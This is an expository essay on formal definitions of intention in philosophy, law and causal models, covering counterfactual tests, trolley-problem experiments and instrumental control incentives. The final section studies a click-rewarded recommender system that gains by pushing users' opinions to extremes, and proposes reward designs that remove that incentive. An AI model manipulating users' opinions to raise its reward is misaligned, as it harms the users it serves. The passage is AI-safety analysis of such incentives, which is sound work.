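Beddor and Goldstein start from the idea that to form an intention is to settle the question of what to do. They represent this question by a *decision problem*, which divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each option the agent is considering. If Barry is deciding what to cook, the options might be hamburgers, halibut and risotto. An agent intends something if and only if it is true in every world where the agent's intentions are fulfilled and it matches either one option or several joined by "or". Barry can intend to cook hamburgers, or to cook either hamburgers or risotto, but he cannot intend the Roman Empire to have fallen in 476, because no combination of his options amounts to that.

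Under the control constraint, an option belongs in the decision problem only if the agent believes that it *might* be under their control. Beddor and Goldstein argue that nobody can rationally deliberate about whether to do something they are sure is out of their control. The constraint handles the police example because the police are not deliberating about whether there was a murder.

Under a further rule, if an agent is considering an option and believes that another action is a necessary means to it, the decision problem must distinguish between taking that action and not taking it. Carol therefore has four options, since she can buy alcohol or not and drink or not. She intends to buy and to drink, but "Carol has a hangover" does not match any combination of the four. Beddor and Goldstein do not require her to consider side effects in the same way, because attention is limited and thinking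 about whether to buy alcohol makes her more likely to end up drunk, unlike thinking about whether to have a hangover.

This works only if her options cover some worlds that she has ruled out, such as those where she drinks but has no hangover. Suppose she is sure that she will have a hangover if and only if she drinks. If we considered only worlds that fit this belief, having a hangover would match the options in which she drinks, and she would intend it after all. Beddor and Goldstein leave open which worlds a decision problem should cover.

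Beddor and Goldstein also consider a version of Carol who thinks about the hangover and decides to drink anyway. If everything she thought about went into her decision problem, she would count as intending the hangover. The control constraint does not rule this out, because she can avoid the hangover by staying sober. They therefore suggest building the decision problem only from actions that the agent believes will help to satisfy her desires, all things considered. Buying alcohol and drinking pass this test, but having a hangover does not. The control constraint also does not rule out that Bob intended to destroy Alice's car, because he had complete control over whether it burned. It explains why he could not burn the garage with the intention that his aunt leave him money, but explaining why he did not intend to destroy the car requires knowing what he was trying to achieve.

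### Saving teeth and paying taxes

Khaitovich and Özgün think this theory still attributes too many intentions. Its options are sets of possible worlds, so two statements that are true in exactly the same worlds match the same options. Beddor and Goldstein refine the theory to consider what a statement is about as well, but they take a simple statement to be about whether it is true. So if two simple statements are true in the same worlds, an agent that intends one must still intend the other.

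Khaitovich and Özgün's first counterexample involves a patient with a severe dental disease. Without treatment he will certainly lose his teeth, and treatment reduces the chance to 50 per cent. When he agrees to treatment, he intends to have a 50 per cent chance of saving his teeth but does not intend to have a 50 per cent chance of losing them, even though he knows that these are two descriptions of the same chance.

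In their other example, a citizen of a monarchy pays her taxes to avoid legal trouble. The monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, so in every world that respects the monarchy's customs, the citizen pays her taxes if and only if the monarch spends them on ceremonies. The citizen knows this, but she need not intend to fund any ceremonies.

The tax case is intuitively convincing, but Beddor and Goldstein might be able to answer it. If the citizen's decision problem also covers worlds where the monarch spends the money on roads, the two statements are no longer equivalent. This reply does not work for the patient, since there is no world where he has a 50 per cent chance of keeping his teeth without a 50 per cent chance of losing them. But it is less clear that he intends only one of these chances. It sounds natural to say that he intends his chance of losing his teeth to be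 50 per cent *rather than 100*. Perhaps "he intends a 50 per cent chance of losing his teeth" sounds wrong only because it suggests that he could have had a lower chance.

Khaitovich and Özgün's repair is to stop identifying a decision problem with a set of options. They treat problems as basic items with no internal structure, and the model specifies which problems each statement would help to solve. In their definition, an agent intends φ if and only if:

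- φ is true in every world where the agent's intentions are fulfilled;
- φ is at least a partial solution to the problem the agent is trying to solve.

Suppose the citizen's problem is how to stay out of trouble. Paying her taxes helps solve it, but funding ceremonies helps only with a different problem, such as how to impress foreign ambassadors. She therefore intends to pay but not to fund the ceremonies, even if she does both in exactly the same worlds. If she were trying to solve both problems, she would intend both. Intention is still closed under entailment in a restricted sense, since an agent intends any necessary consequence of its intentions that also helps solve its problem.

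This gives the verdicts Khaitovich and Özgün want, but largely because the modeller decides what counts as a solution to which problem. They say the citizen does not intend the ceremonies because she has no control over how the monarch spends the money she pays. Yet she could keep her money out of the ceremonies by not paying, just as Carol could avoid a hangover by not drinking. So by "control" they must mean something narrower than the ability to make a difference. They mention accounts on which an agent controls an outcome only if its actions are central to explaining why it happens, but they leave a formal definition for future work.

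In both logics, what an agent intends is a proposition, something that can be true or false. O'Neal (2026) accepts that intentions answer practical questions but argues that their content is more like a command, such as "Pay your taxes!" On this view, the intended outcomes in a causal model would have to be shorthand for something the agent tells itself to do.

### Hoping to win and intending to kill

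Jason has no control over the football, but someone who buys a lottery ticket has a little control over whether they win. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the buyer hopes to win but does not intend to. But Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, denies that anyone intends to win the lottery before buying a ticket, which suggests that buying one might be enough to count as intending to win.

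The philosopher Robert Audi holds that an agent intends a result only if she believes her action will probably achieve it. In a passage quoted in *A Note on Robert Audi on Hope and Intention* (Bayne, 2005), he imagines driving to a station to get help for a stranded motorist. If he thought this had only a very slim chance of helping, he would merely hope to help the motorist by doing it. He also accepts that a poor shot who aims at a fox, expecting to miss, does not intend to hit it, even if she hits it.

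Bayne objects to Audi's view with the example of a tail gunner in the Second World War who fires at an enemy plane but doubts he can bring it down, because he believes he is almost out of ammunition and low on fuel. Then he discovers he has plenty of ammunition and a spare fuel tank, and sees smoke coming from the other plane. If Audi is right, the gunner acquires the intention to shoot the plane down only at this point, although he is doing exactly what he was doing before.

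Criminal law also gives little support to a threshold. Ashton takes an example from Alexander and Kessler, in which an assassin shoots at someone from so far away that he knows he will probably miss. If he kills his target, he directly intended to do so. Otherwise, people could attempt long-shot murders with impunity. An English judge in *R v Mohan* (1976) described direct intent as a decision to bring about the offence "insofar as it lies within the accused's power", which does not require much power. Likelihood matters more for oblique intent, where the person was not aiming at the result. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) explains that even there, the Law Commission for England and Wales proposed asking how likely the side effect would be if the person achieved their aim. Under this test, someone who plants an unreliable bomb on a plane for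 the insurance money cannot escape liability by pointing out that it probably would not have gone off.

No single threshold for the chance of success fits our intuitions about both the lottery and the assassin. Taken at face value, the lottery intuition implies a minimum chance below which an agent can only hope. The assassin case suggests that any chance above zero is enough. A very low threshold might separate these two cases, since even a distant assassin probably has better odds than someone playing a national lottery, but it can't separate cases with equal odds. If the assassin has one chance in a thousand and someone else buys one of a thousand tickets in a village raffle, the assassin still intends to kill, but it still sounds odd to say that the ticket holder intends to win.

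The assassin's ability to aim may not explain why he differs from the ticket holder, who can only wait for the draw. Suppose the assassin instead presses a button, like the one in Joshua Gert's example, that has only one chance in a thousand of killing his victim. If he presses it in order to kill, saying that he was only hoping would be a poor defence.

A better explanation may be that "she intends to win" suggests a plan for the future. People base other decisions on their plans, and it would be foolish to order a new car because of a raffle ticket. Saying that she bought the ticket *in order to* win sounds much less odd. This describes the intention with which she acted, which most of the formal accounts are trying to define. For their purposes, the assassin case is probably a better guide than the lottery case, and an agent can both hope for a result and act with the intention of bringing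 it about.

Control also differs from the chance of success. Jason would have no control over the result even if his team were almost certain to win. The ticket holder's chance is tiny, but all of it depends on her having bought a ticket. A numerical measure of control therefore has to compare the probabilities of an outcome under different choices.

### Thinking that one has control

If Bob's insurance policy had lapsed without his noticing, he could still burn his garage with the intention of collecting the money. Intention therefore depends on the control an agent believes it has, and Ward and colleagues prove a version of this for their own definition of intention.

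English law takes a similar view. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person can be guilty of attempting an impossible crime, and the court considers what they would have intended if the facts had been as they believed. Ashton gives the example of someone who plans to set off a bomb using fake explosives that undercover police sold them. The rule can also help the accused. In *Taaffe* (1984), a man brought cannabis into the country believing it was currency, and he wrongly thought that importing currency was illegal. The court judged him on the facts as he believed them and found him not guilty.

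Control over an outcome is not enough for intention if the agent does not know it has that control. If someone idly flicks a switch they believe is disconnected and cuts the power to the house next door, they have control over their neighbour's lights but do not intend to turn them off. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that we generally do not blame people for outcomes they did not think they could affect, as long as their beliefs were reasonable.

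Some philosophers think people can intend what they believe to be impossible. Anscombe describes someone who is as certain as possible that they will break down under torture, yet is determined not to. In *Impossible Intentions*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri tested whether people without philosophical training agree. In their first experiment, 540 participants read about characters who said things like "It's impossible but I will withstand the torture". On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that the character intended to do it was 5.25, compared with 6.32 when the character thought success was possible.

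A later experiment described a physicist, Sabrina, who believes that a certain proof is impossible but says she will solve it. When participants had to choose whether she does or does not intend to solve it, 94 per cent said she does. This fell to 46 per cent when the options were "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends", and rose to 82 per cent when the story added that she had cancelled all her other work to concentrate on the proof.

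These results count against the claim that the ordinary concept of intention makes such cases impossible. However, Buckwalter and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have fully accepted that success was impossible, and Sabrina's behaviour makes it hard to believe that she had given up all hope. The results also do not show that her intention is rational. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) treats the control constraint as a requirement of rationality, so breaking it is irrational but possible. This weaker constraint is enough for formal accounts that assume agents maximise expected utility, because such an agent would never give up anything to bring about an outcome that it was certain it could not affect. If Sabrina were such an agent and had no doubt that the proof was impossible, she would not have cancelled her other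 work to attempt it.

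## Would the agent still act if the outcome were already assured?

Bob would not have burned down his garage if the insurer had been going to pay him anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turned this kind of test into a definition of intention that also covers outcomes that depend on chance, agents with several reasons and agents with more than two options. They distinguish intending to affect a variable from intending to bring about a particular value of it. A surgeon operating on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, and the intended value is that the patient lives.

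### What the agent believes and wants

The definitions are relative to the agent's epistemic state, which consists of a probability for each scenario it thinks possible and a utility for each way things could turn out. A scenario is a causal model together with one setting of its background factors, so an agent can be unsure about how the world works as well as about the facts. If Bob half suspects that his insurance has lapsed, the fire leads to a payment in only some of his scenarios.

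An older version of this idea did not use utilities. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows who it is. The one with the live bullets is fully responsible for the prisoner's death, but each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each should have thought there was a 1/10 chance that his own shot would kill. Probabilities are enough to calculate blame, but not to determine what any marksman intended, because one who wants to kill the prisoner and one who hopes his rifle holds blanks may have the same beliefs.

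Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that real agents do not have a complete set of probabilities and utilities, and that it is unclear whether maximising expected utility is the right decision rule. They suggest trying their definitions with other rules, such as choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

### Intending the action itself

On this account, an agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and no alternative had a higher expected utility. Bob expected a utility of 20 from burning his garage and 0 from leaving it alone, so he intended to burn it. An epileptic seizure is not intended, because the person has no alternative. If someone acts with a gun to their head, whether they intended the action depends on whether we count refusing, and probably dying, as an alternative.

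Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also use this requirement to deal with Davidson's climber, whose nerves make him let go of the rope. They argue that he did not intend to let go because he had no alternative when his grip loosened, even if he would have let go deliberately at that moment had he stayed calm. This verdict is right, but the modeler has to supply it. Suppose Bob is about to set fire to his garage when his hand shakes and he drops a lit cigarette, which starts the fire. If the model lists "burn" and "don't burn" as his options, their account implies that he burned the garage intentionally, since burning it was the better option. To avoid this, the modeler has to decide beforehand that dropping the cigarette was not a choice, which is much of what a theory of intentional action was supposed to explain.

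### The test for affecting a variable

Most of the work is done by the definition of intending to affect something. An agent intends to affect a set of variables *O* by doing *a* if there is a set *O*′, containing everything in *O* and possibly more, that meets two conditions. The first is an inequality:

Σ Pr(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) ≤ max Σ Pr(*s*) × *u*(*a*′ with *O*′ as under *a*, *s*)

The sums run over the scenarios *s*, and Pr(*s*) is the probability the agent gives to each. The maximum runs over the actions *a*′ in the *reference set*, the alternatives we compare with the agent's action. The second condition, the *minimality condition*, is that the inequality fails for every smaller set made by dropping variables from *O*′.

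The left-hand side is the expected utility of the agent's actual action, *a*. On the right, the agent does *a*′ instead, but an intervention gives the variables in *O*′ the values they would have had under *a*, while everything else follows from *a*′. If the right-hand side is at least as large as the left, an agent guaranteed those values of *O*′ would have no reason to prefer *a* to *a*′.

In Bob's case the left-hand side is 20. If *O*′ contains only the insurance payment and the alternative is leaving the garage alone, the insurer pays him without a fire, but only in the setting where it would have honoured his claim. The right-hand side is then 0.8 × 50 = 40, so the inequality holds and Bob intends to affect the payment. The test therefore offers him the same chance of a payment as the fire would have given him, rather than a certain payment. If *O*′ contains only the loss of Alice's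 car, the right-hand side is 0 and the inequality fails.

The inequality is "less than or equal to" because some actions have no drawback for the agent. If Bob's garage were worthless, he would gain 40 whether he burned it or got the same payments without a fire. He would still have burned it for the money, although he would be indifferent between the two.

The minimality condition also requires the agent to strictly prefer its action to everything in the reference set, because the inequality must fail even for the empty set, which assures the agent of nothing. By this definition, someone who picks one of two equally good charities does not intend to affect anything by picking it *rather than the other*, though they may intend to affect a good deal by picking it rather than keeping the money.

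*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* objects that the right-hand side needs utilities for situations that could never occur. For the owner who bombs a plane to collect the insurance, we have to say what a payout would be worth without an explosion. That seems easy, since money is worth much the same wherever it comes from, but it is much less clear what having finished a marathon would be worth to someone who had not run it.

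### Louis's bomb

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the example of Louis (not the Louis who ran over his uncle) to show why the extra variables in *O*′ are needed. Louis's cousin Rufus stands between him and an inheritance, so Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, and going to jail is worth −200. The example doesn't include a probability of jail, so suppose that planting the bomb carries a 10 per cent chance of it and is certain to kill both diners, who would otherwise live. Planting the bomb is then worth 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80.

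In a second version, Louis wants them both dead, and each death is worth 50. Planting the bomb is still worth 80. What changes is how much he would get by *not* planting it if he could count on one or both of the deaths anyway:

| Deaths assured without the bomb | Value of not planting it, if only Rufus's death matters | Value of not planting it, if each death is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
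| Rufus's | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

If only Rufus's death matters, assuring it is enough to make Louis stay at home, because 100 is more than 80. Assuring Sibella's death makes no difference to him. Assuring both deaths would also keep him at home, but the minimality condition excludes this pair because Rufus's death alone is enough. Louis therefore intends to affect whether Rufus dies but not whether Sibella does. He is still fully to blame for her death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness by how much more likely the agent made an outcome than some alternative would have, and they reduce this if the alternative was costly. Louis could have spared Sibella at no cost to himself, so his degree of blameworthiness for her death is 1, the maximum.

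In the second version, a test that assured one outcome at a time would imply that Louis did not intend to affect either death. If Rufus were going to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, since 80 is more than 50. Likewise, if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Only assuring both deaths removes his reason to act. This is why the definition requires a variable to *belong to* a set that passes the test. The two deaths pass together and neither passes alone, so Louis intends to affect both.

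*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* restates the minimality condition so that it considers only smaller sets that still contain the variable we are asking about. This would count some side effects as intended. In the first version of the story, the smallest set that contains Sibella's death and removes Louis's motive is the pair of deaths, so he would count as intending to affect her death. The original condition avoids this by considering every smaller set, including the one that contains only Rufus's death.

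Even the original condition has an odd consequence if the bomb is riskier. Suppose that each death is worth 50 but the chance of jail is 30 per cent. Planting the bomb is now worth only 40, so Louis would stay at home if *either* death were assured. He therefore intends to affect Rufus's death, and he intends to affect Sibella's. But no set containing both deaths is minimal, so he does not intend to affect the two together. This is probably harmless if we ask about one variable at a time, but it means that we cannot combine an agent's separate intentions into a joint one.

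The definition can also identify means, because an intervention that assures an early link in a causal chain also brings about the later links. In the plane example, the insurance money is worth 100 to the owner, and a shopping trip, the alternative to planting the bomb, is worth 1. Suppose the owner would pay 20 to avoid the passengers' deaths, and nothing can go wrong with the plan. Planting the bomb is then worth 100 − 20 = 80. If the plane were going to explode anyway, the owner could go shopping and still get the money, which is worth 100 + 1 − 20 = 81. So the owner intends to affect the explosion as well as the payment. If only the passengers' deaths were assured, shopping would be worth 1 − 20 = −19, and the owner would still plant the bomb. The method is less reliable when the agent also values the means for its own sake, as with a student who wants good grades as well as the job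 they lead to.

Checking every set of variables can take a long time, since 20 variables already form more than a million sets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suspect the general problem is intractable, but they expect few outcomes to matter to an agent in practice. If we limit *O*′ to a fixed maximum size, computation grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

### Compared with what?

Bob and Louis each had only one alternative to compare their actions with. When an agent has several, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue against putting all of them into the reference set, although doing so seems natural. Their example is Daniel, a philanthropist who cares equally about schools and health clinics. Programme 1 would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, and programme 2 would support 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. He can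 also do nothing, which is worth 0. Programme 1 is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 and programme 2 is worth 2 + 5 − 1 = 6, so he chooses programme 1.

Intuitively, Daniel intends to support both the schools and the clinics. To apply the definition, we need to know what his alternatives would be worth if he could count on some of programme 1's results:

| Results assured | Programme 2 | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
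| None | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 8 | 9 |

If both alternatives are in the reference set, assuring the 5 schools is enough to make Daniel switch, because programme 2 would then be worth 9. Assuring the 4 clinics is not enough, because the best alternative would then be worth only 5. Since assuring the schools is enough on its own, the minimality condition excludes the clinics, and Daniel intends to affect only the schools. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, neither the schools (5) nor the clinics (4) are enough alone to match programme 1's 8, but together they are worth 9, so Daniel intends to affect both.

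Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open which alternative actions belong in the reference set. They recognise that this may look ad hoc, and they give several reasons for restricting the set. There may be too many actions to compare, and people often compare what they are doing only with doing nothing or with what others expect of them. But doing nothing can't be the only alternative in every case, because sometimes it is what the agent did. If a lifeguard stays in his chair while someone drowns, we have to compare this with swimming out.

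They also think that the reference set should sometimes include what society regards as the moral choice. In their example, someone can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and the time and trouble of any rescue at −1. Saving Tom and Jim would also ruin his new shoes, which he values at −10.5. He saves George, which is worth 9, because saving the other two is worth only 8.5. Compared with doing nothing, he acted only to save George. If the reference set includes saving Tom and Jim, he also intended to protect his shoes, because that rescue would have been worth 19 if his shoes had been safe either way.

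This flexibility would be a serious defect if intentions were simply facts about an agent's mind. The rescuer's beliefs and desires are the same whichever reference set we choose, yet whether he acted to protect his shoes seems to depend on what society expects of him. The flexibility could also cause trouble in court, where the prosecution and the defence would presumably favour different reference sets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that judgements about intention, like judgements about causation, depend on the model, and that people may disagree about which model is right.

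A better defence is that "Why did you do that?" often means "Why did you do that rather than something else?", and the answer depends on the alternative. In their example, someone is choosing between two jobs that both pay $1,000. The first would impress his girlfriend and the second would please his parents. The pay is worth 5 to him, his girlfriend's admiration 3, his parents' happiness 2, and the effort of either job -1. He takes the first job. Compared with not working, he took it for the money and to impress his girlfriend. Compared with the second job, he took it only to impress his girlfriend, since he would have earned the money anyway. Both answers are true, but neither fully explains why he took the job.

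Daniel's case suggests that the problem comes from putting different comparisons into one reference set. The clinics give him no reason to prefer programme 1 to programme 2, which supports more of them. They do give him a reason to prefer programme 1 to doing nothing, but the definition considers only the best alternative once something is assured, so the comparison with programme 2 hides the comparison with doing nothing. We could instead compare his action with each alternative separately and report what he intended relative to each. This would give sensible answers about Daniel, the rescuer and the man with two job offers without our having to choose the reference set to fit the desired verdict. The drawback is a longer list of intentions. For example, if Bob could have moved Alice's car first with a little effort, he intended to save himself that effort. But that seems true, and a court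 might well want to know it.

### The operation that failed

A doctor believes that the only way to save a patient with lung cancer is to remove part of the lung. The operation is dangerous, and the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use this case to explain why they need a further definition. The doctor intended to operate, and the operation caused the death, but the doctor did not intend the patient to die.

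Suppose the operation has a 30 per cent chance of success, the patient will certainly die without it, survival has a utility of 100 and the operation itself has a utility of −5. Operating then has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25. If the patient had the same chance of survival without an operation, not operating would have an expected utility of 30, so the doctor would prefer not to operate. The doctor therefore intends to affect whether the patient lives. But this variable has two values, and nothing so far determines which one the doctor is aiming for.

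An agent *intends to bring about* a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, thinks its action could produce that value, and expects at least as much utility from that value as from any other its action could produce. The doctor thinks the operation could lead to either survival or death, and survival is better, so the doctor intends to bring about survival. This is true even though the patient dies, so the definition allows for failed attempts. An agent can also apply it to a plan before carrying it out. In contrast, under the earlier definition, an agent can only have intended an action if it performed that action.

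Ward and colleagues reach the same verdict about a robot surgeon without a separate step for choosing the best value. They ask whether the robot would be as happy to withhold surgery if withholding it also led to the outcome that occurred. It would if the patient survived, but not if the patient died, because the robot operated to avoid that outcome. They keep the reference set, the larger set of outcomes and the minimality condition, but replace the definition of "bring about", partly because an agent may have no influence over its best possible outcome.

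Requiring the best outcome is also demanding. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the definition fits ordinary usage best when the agent's action is almost certain to have a given result. If an operation has only a 30 per cent chance of complete remission, they would say that the doctor *hopes* rather than intends to cure the patient, just as someone buying a lottery ticket hopes to win. They suggest that the definition might then include all reasonably good outcomes, since the doctor might also be happy with a ten-year remission.

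### Trolleys and a brother on the track

The 2018 definition grew out of an earlier model of how people judge one another's intentions. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, used influence diagrams, which graph an agent's decisions, their possible outcomes and the utility of those outcomes. Given the agent's best plan and the best outcome the agent can foresee from it, the agent's intention is a minimal set of parts of that outcome whose removal from the diagram would change the best plan.

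The examples are versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading towards five people and an agent can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. If we remove the one person from the diagram, the agent still throws the switch, so that person's death is a side effect. If we remove the five, the agent has no reason to throw it. In a version where the side track loops back and the trolley stops only if it hits the one person, the model implies that the agent intends the trolley to hit that person but not to kill them.

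Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also designed a trolley case to show that intentions can include later steps of a plan. One switch diverts the trolley from a main track with one person on it to a side track with five, and a second switch diverts it from the side track to an empty one. Throwing the first switch looks monstrous unless we know that the agent intends to throw the second.

Observers usually have to guess what an agent wants. The model represents an observer who starts with probabilities for various kinds of agent, including ones who want people dead and ones who value their family far above strangers. The observer sees the agent throw the switch, discards every kind of agent who would not have thrown it, and works out what the rest would have intended. If someone diverts the trolley from one stranger to five, for instance, the observer can rule out an agent who wants to save as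 many people as possible. If the one person is the agent's brother, there is a more innocent explanation, which is that the agent may have wanted to save him.

To test this, they asked 100 people online about a man named Hank who throws the switch. The tracks always had the standard layout, and each held either Hank's brother or one, two or five strangers, in 11 combinations. Participants said whether it was morally permissible for Hank to throw the switch, whether he did it *in order to* kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to judge whether he thought all lives should be valued equally or only those of loved ones.

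In every combination, participants were more likely to say that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill them, although his action always did both. They were most inclined to think he meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. They also found saving his brother less permissible as the number of strangers he sacrificed grew.

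The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the average answers. The model had five adjustable parameters, and a version with three still reached 0.95. In the best-fitting version, someone who put loved ones first valued a brother as much as 30 strangers. Judgements of permissibility depended 80 per cent on whether Hank seemed to intend harm and 20 per cent on the net number of lives saved.

This is good evidence that people infer intentions by asking what someone would have to want for their action to make sense, but it is weaker evidence for the counterfactual definition itself. The researchers fitted the model's parameters to the same answers they used to test it, and all 11 combinations had the simple layout, with one group on each track. In that layout, a much cruder rule, that people intend whichever effects of their actions they want, would probably make similar predictions. The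 looped track would be a better test, because there the agent needs the trolley to hit someone without wanting it to. For that case, however, the researchers relied on earlier findings that people consider throwing the switch less permissible than on the standard track.

*Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) extends the model to more complicated dilemmas. In one, the second switch fails 90 per cent of the time, so an agent who throws the first switch saves one person but will probably kill five. The agent may want to kill them, or may just be willing to gamble for a small chance of saving everyone. In another, the owner of the train company diverts the trolley from one person and a valuable piece of equipment towards five people. He kills five and saves one, as Hank does in one of the original combinations, but here we naturally conclude that he did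 it to save the equipment.

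## Which variables does an agent gain from controlling?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is used to find an agent's reasons for something it did. Designers of AI systems often have to ask a related question before the system has done anything. For example, a company building a program to recommend posts may want to know whether it would be rewarding the program for changing users' opinions. Everitt and colleagues developed the *instrumental control incentive* for such questions. It depends only on the task and on what the best policies for that task have in common, so the company does not need to know which policy its program will end up with.

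### Letting one variable respond to a different choice

Roughly, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if an optimal agent's expected utility would change if *X* responded as though the agent had made a different decision, while everything else responded to its actual decision. In symbols, every optimal policy must satisfy

E[*U* with *X* as under *d* | *o*] ≠ E[*U* | *o*]

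where *o* is what the agent observes before deciding and *d* is the different decision. The definition covers models with a single decision.

We calculate the left-hand side by running the model twice in each setting. In the first run, the agent does *d*, and we record the value of *X*. In the second run, the agent follows its policy, but we intervene to set *X* to the recorded value and then measure the utility. This is a *nested counterfactual*, because the value we impose in one hypothetical case comes from another.

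Suppose Bob expects a utility of 20 from burning his garage for the insurance. If he burned it but the payment responded as though he had left it alone, he would receive nothing, for a utility of −20. This differs from 20, so he has an incentive to control the payment. If instead Alice's car responded as though he had left the garage alone, the car would survive and Bob would still expect 20, so he has no incentive to control what happens to the car.

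An agent's incentive to control a variable can depend on what the agent observes. If Bob learns from a letter that the insurer will pay, he has an incentive to control the payment. If he learns that the insurer will refuse, he leaves the garage alone and has no such incentive, because he would get no payment whatever he decided.

Everitt and colleagues do not specify whether the inequality must hold for one alternative decision or for all of them. It cannot hold for all of them, because *d* could then be the optimal decision itself, which would change nothing. Ward and colleagues restate the definition so that the inequality only has to hold for one.

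Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test gives the alternative action the effects of the actual one. This test does the reverse, giving the actual decision one of the effects of the alternative. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) calls the intentions found by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's method "additive" and defines a "subtractive" kind that is closer to the incentive. For subtractive intent, however, removing the agent's influence on the variable must make its policy no better than the alternative, not merely change its utility. Suppose Bob also thinks the garage is an eyesore and values the improved view at 5. Burning it is now worth 25, or 20 without the better view. Bob has an incentive to control the view, but he does not intend to improve it in either of Carey's senses, since he would burn the garage for the money anyway.

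The inequality also holds if utility would go *up*. In the earlier example, the owner bombs a plane for an insurance payment of 100 and would pay 20 to avoid the passengers' deaths. Planting the bomb is worth 80 to him, but it would be worth 100 if the passengers fared as though he had gone shopping instead. So there is an incentive on their deaths, even though he would much rather they lived. Everitt and colleagues say that their definition ignores side effects, but it ignores only those that don't affect the agent's utility.

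### Reading incentives off a graph

A designer who knows which variables affect which, but not by how much, can still rule out some incentives. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph permits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through *X* to a utility. A graph permits an incentive if the incentive exists for at least one choice of equations and probabilities that fits the graph.

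To see why the path is necessary, suppose there isn't one. Then either no path leads from the decision to *X*, or none leads from *X* to a utility. In the first case, *X* has the same value whatever the agent does, so making it respond to a different decision changes nothing. In the second, *X* might change, but this cannot affect the agent's utility. Either way, the two sides of the inequality are equal whatever the equations are.

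To show that the path is sufficient, we only need one set of equations that produces an incentive. Let every variable be 0 or 1. Each variable on the path after the decision copies the one before it, and all variables off the path are always 0. The utility at the end of the path then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If *X* responded as though the agent had chosen 0, *X* and every variable after it on the path would be 0, so the utility would fall from 1 to 0. There is therefore an incentive on *X*.

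This second half of the proof shows only that an incentive is possible. A real system with the same graph may have equations under which *X* matters little or not at all. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive exists when the graph permits one, and that the graph does not show how strong it would be. A missing path is therefore much more informative than a path. Ward and colleagues prove that their definition of intention has the same graphical test, so the same caution applies to it.

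The graph also has to represent the causes correctly, and a record of decisions and results may not be enough to check this. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, *D* is 0 or 1, *X* copies it, and the utility is *X* + *D*. A second model defines the utility as 2*D* and has no arrow from *X* to the utility. The two models make the same predictions for every policy, but only the first has an incentive on *X*. When *D* is 1, making *X* respond as though *D* were 0 would reduce the utility from 2 to 1 in the first model but leave it at 2 in the second.

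### A recommender that can shift opinions

The main safety example from Everitt and colleagues is a program that chooses posts to show to a user and gets a reward for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect the clicks. A causal path therefore runs from the decision through the user's opinions to the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the program might get more clicks by making users more emotional, because it may be easier to predict what emotional users will click on.

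We can add some numbers to see whether there is actually an incentive. Suppose the user starts with moderate opinions. Political posts make these opinions extreme, and apolitical posts leave them as they were. The table gives the clicks for each combination, along with the clicks we would predict from the user's *original* opinions:

| Posts | User's opinions after the posts | Actual clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
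|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | Moderate | 8 | 8 |
| Apolitical | Extreme | 5 | 8 |
| Political | Moderate | 6 | 6 |
| Political | Extreme | 12 | 6 |

If the reward is the number of actual clicks, political posts earn 12 and apolitical posts earn 8, so the optimal policy is to show political posts. If the user's opinions instead responded as though the program had shown apolitical posts, the user would stay moderate and click on only 6 of the political posts. Because the reward would change from 12 to 6, there is an incentive to control the user's opinions. If moderate users also clicked on 12 political posts, the graph would be the same but there would be no incentive.

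Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the program for predicted clicks instead, using a separate model of the user's original preferences. The optimal policy is then to show apolitical posts, for a reward of 8. If the user's opinions responded as though the program had shown political posts, they would become extreme, but the reward would still be 8. The program therefore has no incentive to change the user's opinions, and the graph no longer permits one, because no path leads from the changed opinions to the reward. The program still has an incentive to control the predicted clicks, so it still has to find posts that the user would like.

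This works only if the predictions are about the original opinions. If the company trained the model on users who had been reading political posts for weeks, the model might predict 12 clicks for political posts. The program would then show those posts and shift the user's opinions as before, although the graph would have no path through those opinions. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, warn more generally that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. They suggest training the model on users who have each seen only one post.

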